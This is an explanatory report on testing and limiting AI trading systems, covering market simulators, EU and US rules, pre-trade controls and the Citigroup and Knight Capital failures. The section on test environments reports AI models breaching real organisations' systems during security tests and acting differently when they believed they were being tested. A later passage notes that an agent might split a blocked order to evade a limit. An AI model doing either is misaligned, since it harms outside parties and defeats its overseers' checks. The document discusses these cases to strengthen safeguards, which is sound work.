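An agent-based simulator replaces the recorded traders with programs that can respond. *ABIDES* (2019) introduced an open-source simulator of the same name that models individual traders, an exchange and the delays between them. *When Quotes Crumble* (2026) uses several kinds of program in such a market. Some send random orders, mostly near the start and end of the day. Others trade more heavily at those times and tend to follow recent price moves. Simulated market makers post orders at several prices and keep replacing them as the price moves.

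Balch and colleagues used ABIDES to compare replay with simulation. In the replay, they sent a single order for twice the number of shares available at the best price. They repeated this test with 100 purchases and 100 sales at different moments in a recorded morning. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. This was almost inevitable because nearly all the later orders came from the recording.

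The simulation had 100 simple traders who estimated the share's value from imperfect information. Each simulated session ran twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, so any difference in price came from that order. This time the price settled at a new level. The large order had changed how many shares the traders held and the quotes they saw, so they placed different orders.

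The simulated result is closer to most models of how large orders move prices, but Balch and colleagues do not claim that simulation is more realistic overall. Nobody can rerun a real trading day with one order removed, so there is no true result to compare either method with.

Other simulators do without individual traders. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, used two years of data on four US shares to estimate how likely each type of order is in a given state of the book. They then added a memory of recent trading:

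*φ* = Σ *ε* √*V* (1 + *t*/50)^(−3/2)

Each past trade adds one term to the sum, where *V* is the trade's size relative to a typical order, *ε* is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and *t* is the number of seconds since the trade. After 50 seconds, a trade has about 35% of its original weight. When *φ* is positive, the simulator multiplies the weight given to further sales by *e*^(0.036*φ*). Just after a purchase 25 times the typical size, for example, *φ* is 5 and sales get about 20% more weight. As a result, the price partly falls back once the buying stops, as it tends to in real markets.

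Noble and colleagues then ran a trading strategy with and without the effect of its own orders. Without that effect, profit kept rising as they let the strategy hold more shares, but with it, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain position size. A firm that sets its position limit from a replay could therefore set it far too high.

The size of the effect in this simulator is partly an assumption, because Noble and colleagues chose the figure of 0.036 to reproduce a theoretical curve. Their results follow from that curve and do not measure how strongly a real market would respond. A firm with records of its own large orders can fit the simulator to those records.

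The simulator also leaves out much of what makes markets dangerous. It produces fewer extreme price moves than real markets, and its conditions don't vary from day to day. The data exclude the first and last half hour of trading. Noble and colleagues could not estimate the odds of winning a race between fast traders, so users have to supply them.

Agent-based simulators can include sudden shocks and unusual traders, but only those their designers think of. A firm does not know its rivals' strategies, and simple simulated traders are a poor substitute for other firms' AI. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) finds that its simulated markets fall into three states, which it calls collapsed, continuous and frozen, and that the market can respond very differently to the same strategy in each. It recommends testing strategies in simulation both before and after they go live. Its simulations reproduce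 several realistic behaviours, but this is a weaker test than predicting how a real market responds to a firm's own orders.

A sensible firm would run its model against several different populations of simulated traders, including some in which most buyers disappear. If the model makes money against only one of them, it may have learned a quirk of that simulation.

### Testing at twice the peak load

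Article 10 requires two load tests as part of a firm's yearly self-assessment. One uses twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and the other uses twice its highest trading volume. The tests cover the firm's trading systems and its controls, including the ability to cancel all orders, and must not affect production systems.

The article does not define the period over which a firm should measure its peak, and the choice greatly affects how demanding the test is. Suppose the busiest day had 40 million messages. Over eight and a half hours that averages about 1,300 a second, and doubling it gives 2,600. If the busiest single second had 50,000 messages, a test at a steady 2,600 a second would fall far short of the load the system has already faced. The firm should also test at double the rate of its busiest second.

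ESMA considers the message test relatively straightforward and the volume test harder, because the volume test runs from creating an order to processing the finished trade. ESMA asks for a reasonable level of assurance from the volume test.

A load test shows whether the software keeps up, but the model may still make bad decisions in a crisis. Article 5 also requires algorithms to work in stressed markets, so the firm needs to test scenarios with missing prices, sudden falls and buyers withdrawing. It should also run these scenarios under heavy load, because a large model that normally answers in 200 microseconds may take much longer when thousands of requests are waiting. By the time its decision arrives, the data may have changed enough to make that decision wrong.

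### Small live orders, then larger ones

Before the first live order, the firm can run the model on live market data with no way to send orders to the venue. This shows how the model handles current conditions and whether the data arrives as expected. The firm can find out how well the tests predicted real trading only by placing real orders.

Article 8 requires a firm to set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of venues. A firm can use these limits to define the stages of a release. In the following invented example, every share costs €20.

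| Stage | Largest order | Largest position in each share | Shares covered | Venues | Loss if all positions fall 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 shares | 500 | 1 | 1 | €200 |
| Extended pilot | 500 shares | 2,000 | 5 | 1 | €4,000 |
| Normal use | 1,000 shares | 5,000 | 20 | 3 | €40,000 |

During the pilot, the firm compares the prices it pays with those the simulator predicted. If the real costs are much higher, the firm should correct the simulator and repeat the earlier tests before raising any limit.

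Success at one order size is weak evidence of success at the next. Noble and colleagues note that the effect of a large order on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size. If buying 100 shares raises the average price paid by 0.1 cents, the order costs an extra 10 cents. Buying 1,000 shares would then raise the average price by about 0.32 cents and cost an extra €3.16, about 32 times as much for ten times the shares. The firm should therefore treat each increase as a new test and be ready to return to the previous stage without a long debate.

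### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's 2025 review is the most useful public account of how firms carry out these steps. The regulator chose large, medium and small firms and read each one's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It then requested data and held meetings on the areas that needed a closer look.

The review is therefore good evidence about firms' procedures but weaker evidence about how well their tests work. The FCA describes findings as true of "some" or "many" firms without giving numbers, and it does not discuss AI separately.

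Most firms carried out the required conformance tests, and some ran many more than the venue asked for. Others had poorly defined procedures and kept poor records. In simulation, firms invented stressful scenarios, used past periods of market stress, or did both. The better firms added new episodes of stress to their test data soon after they happened, and ran simulations regularly instead of waiting for a new algorithm.

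At other firms, the simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few scenarios. Some firms focused on testing whether the algorithm worked and left market abuse mainly to post-trade surveillance, which is a serious gap for a learned policy. A firm can look for spoofing in a simulation where other traders respond to the algorithm. Balch and colleagues cite earlier research in which a simulated trader manipulated prices this way.

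Firms were more careful about release, deploying algorithms slowly and in phases. Some sent small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many gave an established algorithm a full new review before using it in another market. The weaknesses were missing written procedures and unclear responsibility for each step. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm.

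The FCA found similar gaps when it looked at AI across financial services in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator expects firms to stress-test AI systems and keep checking agents after release.

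The FCA also helps firms test AI in live use, and in April 2026 it named eight more firms for its programme, including Barclays and UBS (FCA, 2026). The listed uses include investment support, payments by agents and checks for money laundering, but not placing orders on a trading venue. The programme's evaluation is due in early 2027 and may be more informative about live testing in general than about trading.

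### When retraining calls for new tests

Under RTS 6, a firm must retest its trading system after a substantial change. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change before it reaches production, in a depth proportionate to the change. The firm must tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk managers about changes in what the system does. It must also record when each change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

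ESMA's non-binding guidance defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Retraining usually fits that definition, although ESMA recommends only that firms consider retesting afterwards. It is safest to treat retraining as a material change unless the firm can show that the model still behaves as before.

Small recalibrations are harder to judge one at a time. Suppose a firm recalibrates a model every night and retests it only if its average order grows by more than 5% overnight. If the average grows by 1% each night, no single change triggers a test. After 60 trading days, the average order is 82% larger (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82), and the firm has never tested the model at anything close to that size.

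The firm can fix this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed the full set of tests, rather than with yesterday's. The same 5% threshold would then trigger a test on the fifth night. Besides measuring order size, the firm could give every version the same few thousand market situations and count how many decisions differ from those of the tested version.

If a policy learns continuously, a firm cannot test the exact version that will trade, because the policy changes during testing. The firm can instead freeze the version that trades, let a copy learn in the sandbox, and release the copy as a new version after testing. For an agent built on another company's language model, the firm should choose a fixed version of that model and treat any replacement as a change. ESMA's list of changes that may call for retesting includes new outside providers and data feeds.

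Firms can also misclassify changes. Some firms in the FCA review checked for material changes that staff had wrongly labelled as minor. Others required a senior manager to approve every change, which avoids the problem but could lead to hurried approvals if a model changes every night.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a model completes 1,000 simulated days without a serious failure. If the days are independent and the chance of failure on each is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest *p* that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

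*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year of 250 trading days is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^250, or about 53%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 days without a failure are too few to show it.

| Independent days without failure | Highest daily failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of a failure in 250 days at that rate |
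|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 14% |
| 14,600 | 0.02% | 5% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, the firm would need about 58 years of clean trading days.

Real test days are not independent, so they usually provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. Volatile days tend to follow volatile days, and results from a quiet year are little guide to a crisis. Simulated days are even more alike because they share the same software, the same assumptions and often the same historical data. If a firm produces 1,000 test days by running 100 recorded days ten times each, and the result depends mainly on the recorded day, it has about 100 independent tests, so the first row of the table applies.

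Retraining weakens the record further, because the days without a failure came from the old version. If a firm retrains its model monthly, each version trades for only about 21 days. Even if a version has no failures in that time, its daily failure rate could be as high as 13%, unless the firm can show that results from earlier versions still apply.

The firm will therefore learn more from testing situations that it has chosen because they are likely to break the model than from testing more ordinary days, although the results will no longer give a failure rate.

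### When the test environment is the problem

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a test can itself do harm. In July, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had reached the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the earliest case was in April, and that two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

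A configuration error caused the breaches. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the outside company running the environment knew about the connection. OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach nine days earlier, but in that case the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

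Anthropic stopped its security tests and promised closer monitoring of test records, better tools for investigating them, and stricter checks on environments run by other companies. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The configuration error supports that assessment, though it is Anthropic's own.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six, so spot checks would probably have missed the problem.

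The equivalent mistake in trading would be to tell an agent that its money is imaginary while the test program holds a login for a live account. Instructions to the agent are no protection against real orders. Before each series of tests, the firm should try to reach the live venue and broker from inside the sandbox and confirm that both attempts fail. It should also watch the real accounts during the tests, since the sandbox's own records may not show that an order got out.

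The same incidents offer some evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are in a test. One of Anthropic's models stopped once it concluded that the system it had reached was real. Another continued after recognising that its target was probably real, and in some runs reasoned that the target must still be part of the exercise. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's explanation that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real". Six runs are too few to estimate how common this is, and nobody has shown the same effect in a trading agent.

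Firms still have reason to distrust a good result from an obviously artificial test. An agent might take larger risks with money it treats as imaginary, or follow its instructions more carefully when it detects a test. A learned policy that handles only market data can show a similar difference without recognising the test, because orders trade more easily in the simulator. In either case, the firm can compare the system's trading frequency, order sizes and cancellation rate in the sandbox with those in the pilot. If the figures differ by more than market conditions can explain, the sandbox results are not a sound basis for raising the limits.

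## Limiting orders before they reach the market

Testing cannot prove that a model is safe, so a firm also needs limits that hold when the model behaves unexpectedly. Article 15 of RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted in 2016, lists the pre-trade controls that a firm must apply. The settings below are invented examples for a share that trades at €20.

| Control | Example setting | What it stops | What still passes |
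|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of a reference price | A purchase at €22.00 | A purchase at €20.90 |
| Maximum order value | €120,000 | 7,000 shares at €20 | 5,000 shares of the wrong company at €20 |
| Maximum order volume | 5,000 shares | 100,000 shares | Twenty orders of 5,000 |
| Message limit | 200 a second | The 201st message in a second | 190 a second, all day |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 10 runs of a strategy | Any further run, until a designated person switches the strategy back on | Ten runs of a faulty strategy |

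The value and volume limits each catch orders that the other misses. A limit of 5,000 shares allows a €3 million order for a share priced at €600, while a limit of €120,000 allows an order for six million shares at two cents each. The volume check also works without a price, which helps when a data feed fails.

Price collars have to limit both the price of each order and the total price move over a period of time. If the gateway accepts any sale within 5% of the last price, a faulty program can push the price down 5%, then another 5% from there. After ten such steps, the price is about 40% lower, and the gateway has accepted every order. A second collar, set at 8% either side of the price half an hour earlier, would block the second step.

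The message limit covers new orders, changes and cancellations. If all three share a single count, a burst of new orders could use up the allowance and leave the firm unable to cancel them. The gateway could reserve part of the allowance for changes and cancellations, for example by capping new orders at 150 of the 200 messages.

The throttle is the hardest of these controls to apply to AI. The runs of a rule such as "sell 1,000 shares whenever the price falls 1%" are easy to count, but a learned policy that makes a decision every tenth of a second has no obvious runs. ESMA lets a firm leave out a control that does not fit if the firm justifies the omission in its yearly self-assessment. It would be better to count something else, such as purchases of the same share without a sale in between, or the orders an agent places on a single instruction.

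### Position and credit limits

Article 15 also requires limits on what the firm may come to own or owe. A position limit has to include resting orders. If the firm holds 4,000 shares and has resting orders to buy another 700, a new order to buy 1,000 could take it to 5,700, so a gateway with a limit of 5,000 should refuse it. Resting sales should not offset resting purchases, because the purchases may trade without the sales.

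A credit limit caps how much a client can commit. If a broker allows a client €50,000 and the client already has €30,000 of unfilled buy orders, the broker should refuse any new buy order above €20,000.

Firms must base these limits on their capital, strategy and experience, including how long they have traded with algorithms and how much they rely on outside vendors. By that reasoning, even a long-established firm should start with low limits when it buys a new AI system from a vendor.

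### Hard blocks, soft blocks and split orders

ESMA's February 2026 briefing divides pre-trade controls into hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. Hard blocks are compulsory for algorithmic trading firms, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones. A firm with a hard limit of €120,000 might set a soft limit at €80,000. ESMA suggests that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order details.

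Having to re-enter an order after a soft block makes a person stop and think, but a trading agent can re-enter it in milliseconds, a hundred times in a row. When an AI system triggers a soft block, the gateway should hold the order until a person has looked at it.

Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the hard limits together, and no one may override a limit without a thorough review, even with someone else's consent. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it alone. In exceptional circumstances, Article 15 allows a firm to submit a specific blocked order once risk management has verified it and a designated person has authorised it, but the limit stays in place for every other order.

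Written rules about who may change a limit achieve little if the software lets anyone change it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes an example at Citigroup's London trading firm. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders there changed the maximum order value in one quoting system about 985 times without the approval that company policy required, and they did not know they needed it.

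ESMA also treats splitting a blocked order as a way of overriding the block. Otherwise, a trader whose €1 million order hits the €120,000 limit could send ten orders of €100,000. An AI agent might do this without aiming to evade the limit, if it responds to the error message by trying a smaller number, as it would with any other tool. To prevent this, the gateway could refuse further orders in the same share and direction until someone has reviewed the first refusal.

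Algorithms also split orders as a normal way to trade, often cutting a large parent order into many small child orders. ESMA expects firms to apply value or volume limits to both. Splitting an order is dangerous when no one checks the whole transaction again. In May 2018, Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for two million shares with no price limit. With no sale to match it, the purchase drove up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

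### A loop that passes every order check

Suppose an algorithm splits a $10 million purchase into 1,000 child orders of $10,000 and sends 200 a second, finishing in five seconds. If a software fault makes it start again from the first child order each time it finishes, it will have sent $120 million of orders after one minute and $1.2 billion after ten.

| Check | Limit | Value checked | Result |
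|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each child order | $50,000 | $10,000 | Every order passes |
| Value of the parent order | $15 million | $10 million | Passes once, and nobody enters another parent |
| Messages per second | 300 | 200 | Every order passes |
| Total of the child orders | $10 million | Running total | Order 1,001 fails |

Lowering the limit on each order would not help unless the firm lowered it below $10,000, which would also block the legitimate purchase. The cumulative check works because it compares each child order with what the parent has left. If *F* is the value already bought, *R* the value still resting, *N* the new order and *P* the parent, the gateway accepts the new order only if

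*F* + *R* + *N* ≤ *P*

At order 1,001, the left side is $10,010,000, so the gateway rejects the order. The formula leaves out cancelled orders because an algorithm may legitimately cancel a child order and resend it at a better price. The gateway should free the cancelled order's amount only after the venue confirms the cancellation, because the order may still trade before then.

The same loop could get past this check if the fault lay one step earlier and created a new $10 million parent order each time, because each parent would start with a fresh total. A $25 million cap on the whole strategy would stop the loop halfway through the third parent order. The firm should also store the running totals where a restart cannot reset them to zero.

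In May 2021, a loop at Citigroup turned one client order into 1,066,493 child orders at about 600 a second, which suggests that it ran for about half an hour. In January, the business had asked its technology team to switch off some checks that another system already performed. A software bug switched off three more, including the check for duplicate orders. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the alert depended on the check that was off, and the exchange noticed the problem instead. A firm can guard against this by closing the gateway's link to the venue each morning and sending the gateway a few orders it should reject.

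### How Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. It was a public holiday in the UK, and one of the tools for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order in directly. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million in the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

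The trader checked the value, but the index price feed was down and the system used a price of −1 instead. The value box showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other boxes on the screen showed the true total.

A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 hard blocks among them. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. One soft block was a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but without price data it showed only a message that the system could not find the basket's value. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

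| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused more, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest went to an algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
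| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so the trader had time to spot the mistake and cancel the order after about 14 minutes. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The crash is often linked to the Nordic markets because Stockholm's main index sold off for five minutes. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) cites Bloomberg's figure that European markets had lost €300 billion at one point. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the falls, and other traders' reactions may have added to them.

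Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

Both regulators identified the same missing control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, but that was far too high for a desk selling $58 million across 349 stocks. The FCA also found that a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup applied that block to orders sent straight to the market, but not to those sent through the algorithm.

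Within two weeks, Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion, the level already in use in New York. This limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is almost three times what Citigroup sold that morning. A mistaken basket of $3 billion would still pass. Spread over 349 stocks, it would average less than $9 million per stock, so it would probably also pass the new limit of $250 million per stock.

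An AI agent filling in the same form could make the same mistake and might accept the false value just as readily. The gateway should therefore refuse any order it cannot value. Citigroup's case also prompted ESMA and national regulators to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had the controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

### The US Market Access Rule

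In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar platform, whether for themselves or for clients. Before the rule, some brokers let clients send orders under the broker's identity without any checks, which was called naked access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 and nobody notices for two minutes, the orders total $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a limit on order size would miss this fault too.

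Brokers have had to comply since July 2011. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be mistakes. RTS 6 is more specific about the types of control a firm needs.

The US rule requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", because the SEC understood that some brokers simply trusted their clients' assurances. A hedge fund therefore can't set the limits that its broker applies to the fund's trading agent. A narrow exception covers clients that are brokers themselves. According to National Law Review, SEC staff have said that such a client may take over specific regulatory checks if it is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. A broker may also use another company's risk software, as long as it keeps exclusive control and does its own due diligence.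 The broker probably wouldn't have exclusive control if the vendor's AI could adjust the limits without its approval.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which restricts trades at prices worse than those quoted on other venues. This is its main proposal, as Morrison Foerster explains in *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). The SEC also proposed a minor amendment to the Market Access Rule, because that rule refers to Rule 611. The summary does not suggest that brokers would lose control of the limits or gain new freedom to delegate them. The SEC (2026) took comments until 17 August, and the Market Access Rule's existing text applies unless the SEC adopts the change.

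### Setting limits for an unpredictable model

ESMA expects firms to calibrate their limits with quantitative data and to consider the full range of signals a model could produce, including signals from "non-deterministic technologies". These can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models often do. A trained forecasting network usually produces the same output from the same input, but nobody can list its outputs for every input in advance. In both cases, the largest order seen in testing may be well below the largest order the system could send.

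The firm should start with the loss it can bear, which does not depend on the model. If it can afford to lose €20,000 on one company's shares and wants to survive a 10% fall in their price, its largest position is €20,000 / 0.10 = €200,000, or 10,000 shares at €20. It can then set the limit on each order low enough that several bad orders in a row would not reach that maximum.

Next, the firm can feed the trading code every signal that the connection to the model allows, including absurd ones. Suppose the code buys 200 shares for each 0.1% rise the model forecasts, and the highest forecast in testing was 0.5%, which produced an order for 1,000 shares. If the connection accepts forecasts of up to 5%, the same code could order 10,000. The firm could cut off forecasts at 0.6% and set the gateway's limit at 1,200 shares, so that two separate limits restrict the order from an extreme forecast.

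Repeating one instruction many times shows how often a limit will refuse an agent's orders. If the gateway refuses none of 300 independent attempts, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), or five refusals a day for an agent that places 500 orders a day. Repetition is much less useful for finding the worst order the agent might send, so the firm shouldn't set the limit just above the largest order in the sample.

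ESMA also expects firms to record how often each limit triggers. If the number of refused orders doubles after retraining, the model's behaviour has probably changed, and the firm should find out why before considering a higher limit. A limit that never triggers may be too loose, or the model may be behaving well. The firm can tell which by working out how much it would lose if a fault used the whole limit.

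### Tight limits or loose ones

A tight price limit can block good orders just when markets are most volatile. A share with an annual volatility of 25% typically moves about 1.6% in a day. If daily moves followed a bell curve, the share would close outside a collar set 5% either side of the previous close about once in 670 days. If volatility rose to 100%, the typical daily move would be 6.3%, and the share would close outside the collar on about 43% of days. Real prices make large moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so even at 25% volatility the share would close outside the collar more often than once in 670 days.

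Blocking an order does more harm when the order would have reduced the firm's risk. A firm that has sold shares it doesn't own may lose more money every minute that its gateway blocks it from buying them back. The gateway can apply wider price limits to orders that shrink a position, as long as it takes the position from its own records and prevents the order from pushing the position past zero.

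People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up warning that some orders had a price limit. The warning was correct, but the trader said it appeared often because of problems with market data.

Loose limits do no harm until a fault occurs. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, Citigroup widened one of its price controls from 5% to 15%. The control suspended trading in a share once the price had moved by that percentage since the order arrived. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the mistaken basket, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that a 5% setting would have reduced the amount sold.

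A rough calculation can help a firm choose a position limit. Suppose that cutting the limit from €1 million to €100,000 blocks 20 extra legitimate orders a year, at a cost of €500 each, or €10,000 in total. If a fault fills the position and the price then moves 5% against the firm, the lower limit saves €45,000, so it is worth the cost if such a fault happens more than once every four and a half years. If the lower limit blocked 200 extra orders in a volatile year, it would take more than two faults that year to justify the €100,000 cost, unless the loss from each fault also grew.

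Tight limits are the better default for an AI system with a short track record. Most refused orders cost the firm only a missed profit, and the firm can use the Article 15 exception for the rare order that matters more. It can also prepare a wider set of limits for volatile days, approve it in advance and set it to expire automatically after a day or two.

### Faults that no check on single orders can catch

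An order can have a normal size and price and still be wrong. For example, an agent might misread an instruction and buy 1,000 shares instead of selling them. The gateway can catch this error only if it has its own copy of the instruction.

The order checks and the position limit don't catch small losses on many trades, like those of the model that kept shifting its quotes the wrong way, so only a cap on total losses stops them. The order checks can also miss manipulation, because each order may be valid and only the pattern of orders reveals it.

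Other faults are spread across accounts or firms. A client with a €50,000 limit at each of four brokers can commit €200,000 without any broker refusing an order. Within one firm, five AI systems may each stay within their own limits while all buying the same share. A firm-wide limit would catch that. To catch five systems buying different shares that all fall together, it would also have to account for how the shares' prices move together.

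Pre-trade controls do not help when the fault is a missing order. If a policy that should hedge each purchase with a sale stops selling, the gateway has nothing to reject, and the firm's exposure grows until the purchases reach the position limit.

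## Detecting a fault in time

Some faults get past every check on an order, so a firm also has to watch its systems while they trade and notice quickly when one goes wrong. Knight Capital had several chances to notice the fault in its software on 1 August 2012 and missed them all. An AI system connected to the market in the same way could do the same damage as Knight's ordinary software did.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

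The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without end if it ran.

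In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, so the flag now started the new function on those seven and Power Peg on the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

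The first warnings were 97 automatic e-mails that Knight's systems sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m., well before trading began. The e-mails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

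Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That made things worse because new customer orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

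By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

### How much Knight lost, and how fast

Reports put the loss at either $440 million or $460 million. The lower figure is Knight's own estimate from the following day, quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) raised the total to $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. The fees account for only a small part of the increase, and the results do not explain the other $17.6 million. The later total is the better one to use.

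A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. But Knight did not lose the money steadily, because part of the loss came from getting rid of the positions. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that the losses seem to have arisen when Knight sold shares whose prices its own buying had pushed up. *Knight Capital's Surprise $7 Billion Bounty* (Albinus) cites press reports that Knight still held $4.6 billion at the end of the day. The exchange was little help, cancelling trades in only six of the 148 stocks it reviewed, The Trade reported.

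The growth of the position shows more clearly how soon Knight could have caught the fault. Purchases and sales together came to $6.65 billion in 2,700 seconds, or about $2.5 million a second. The account where they collected had a limit of $2 million, so at the average rate Knight would have exceeded it within the first second. The orders continued because Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop them. Its main monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

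### Detection, decision and action

A firm's response time has three parts: noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do, and doing it. Knight's staff noticed the positions almost at once, but deciding what to do took most of the 45 minutes because they were looking for the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A position far over its limit is reason enough to stop trading, and staff can look for the cause afterwards.

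In the EU, Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time, including its clients' trading, for as long as it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk management function or another independent risk control function. This second monitor can be an outside company, but it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, and considers that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader. The people Knight left to deal with its problem would not have met that standard.

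Article 16 also requires an alert within five seconds of the event. It sets no fixed time limit for acting on the alert, requiring only that action be taken "as soon as possible". Suppose a faulty system sends 1,000 orders a second, each for €2,000 of shares, and all of them trade. The times below are assumptions, apart from the five seconds.

| | A person decides | The system stops itself |
|---|---|---|
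| Detection | 5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Decision | 30 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Action | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| Orders sent in the meantime | 36,000 | About 110 |
| Value | €72 million | About €220,000 |

A firm whose alert appeared exactly at the legal deadline would already have sent €10 million of orders, however quickly the person then decided.

The firm can work out which stops have to be automatic by dividing the largest unwanted position it can bear by the value its system can trade each second. If it can bear €500,000, it has a quarter of a second to stop the system above, which is too short for a person to make the decision. A trading agent that places one €2,000 order every ten seconds would take about 42 minutes to reach the same amount, which is long enough for a person to decide if someone is watching.

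### What each trigger misses

A trigger raises an alarm or stops trading when a measurement crosses a threshold. RTS 6 leaves most of the choice of triggers to the firm.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Steady losses, even from small trades | Losses that appear only when the firm sells |
| Position | Uncontrolled buying or selling | Losses from trading back and forth |
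| Message rate | Fast loops | Slow faults and wrong decisions at normal speed |
| Mismatch with venue records | Lost, duplicate or unexplained trades | Bad trades that both sides record correctly |
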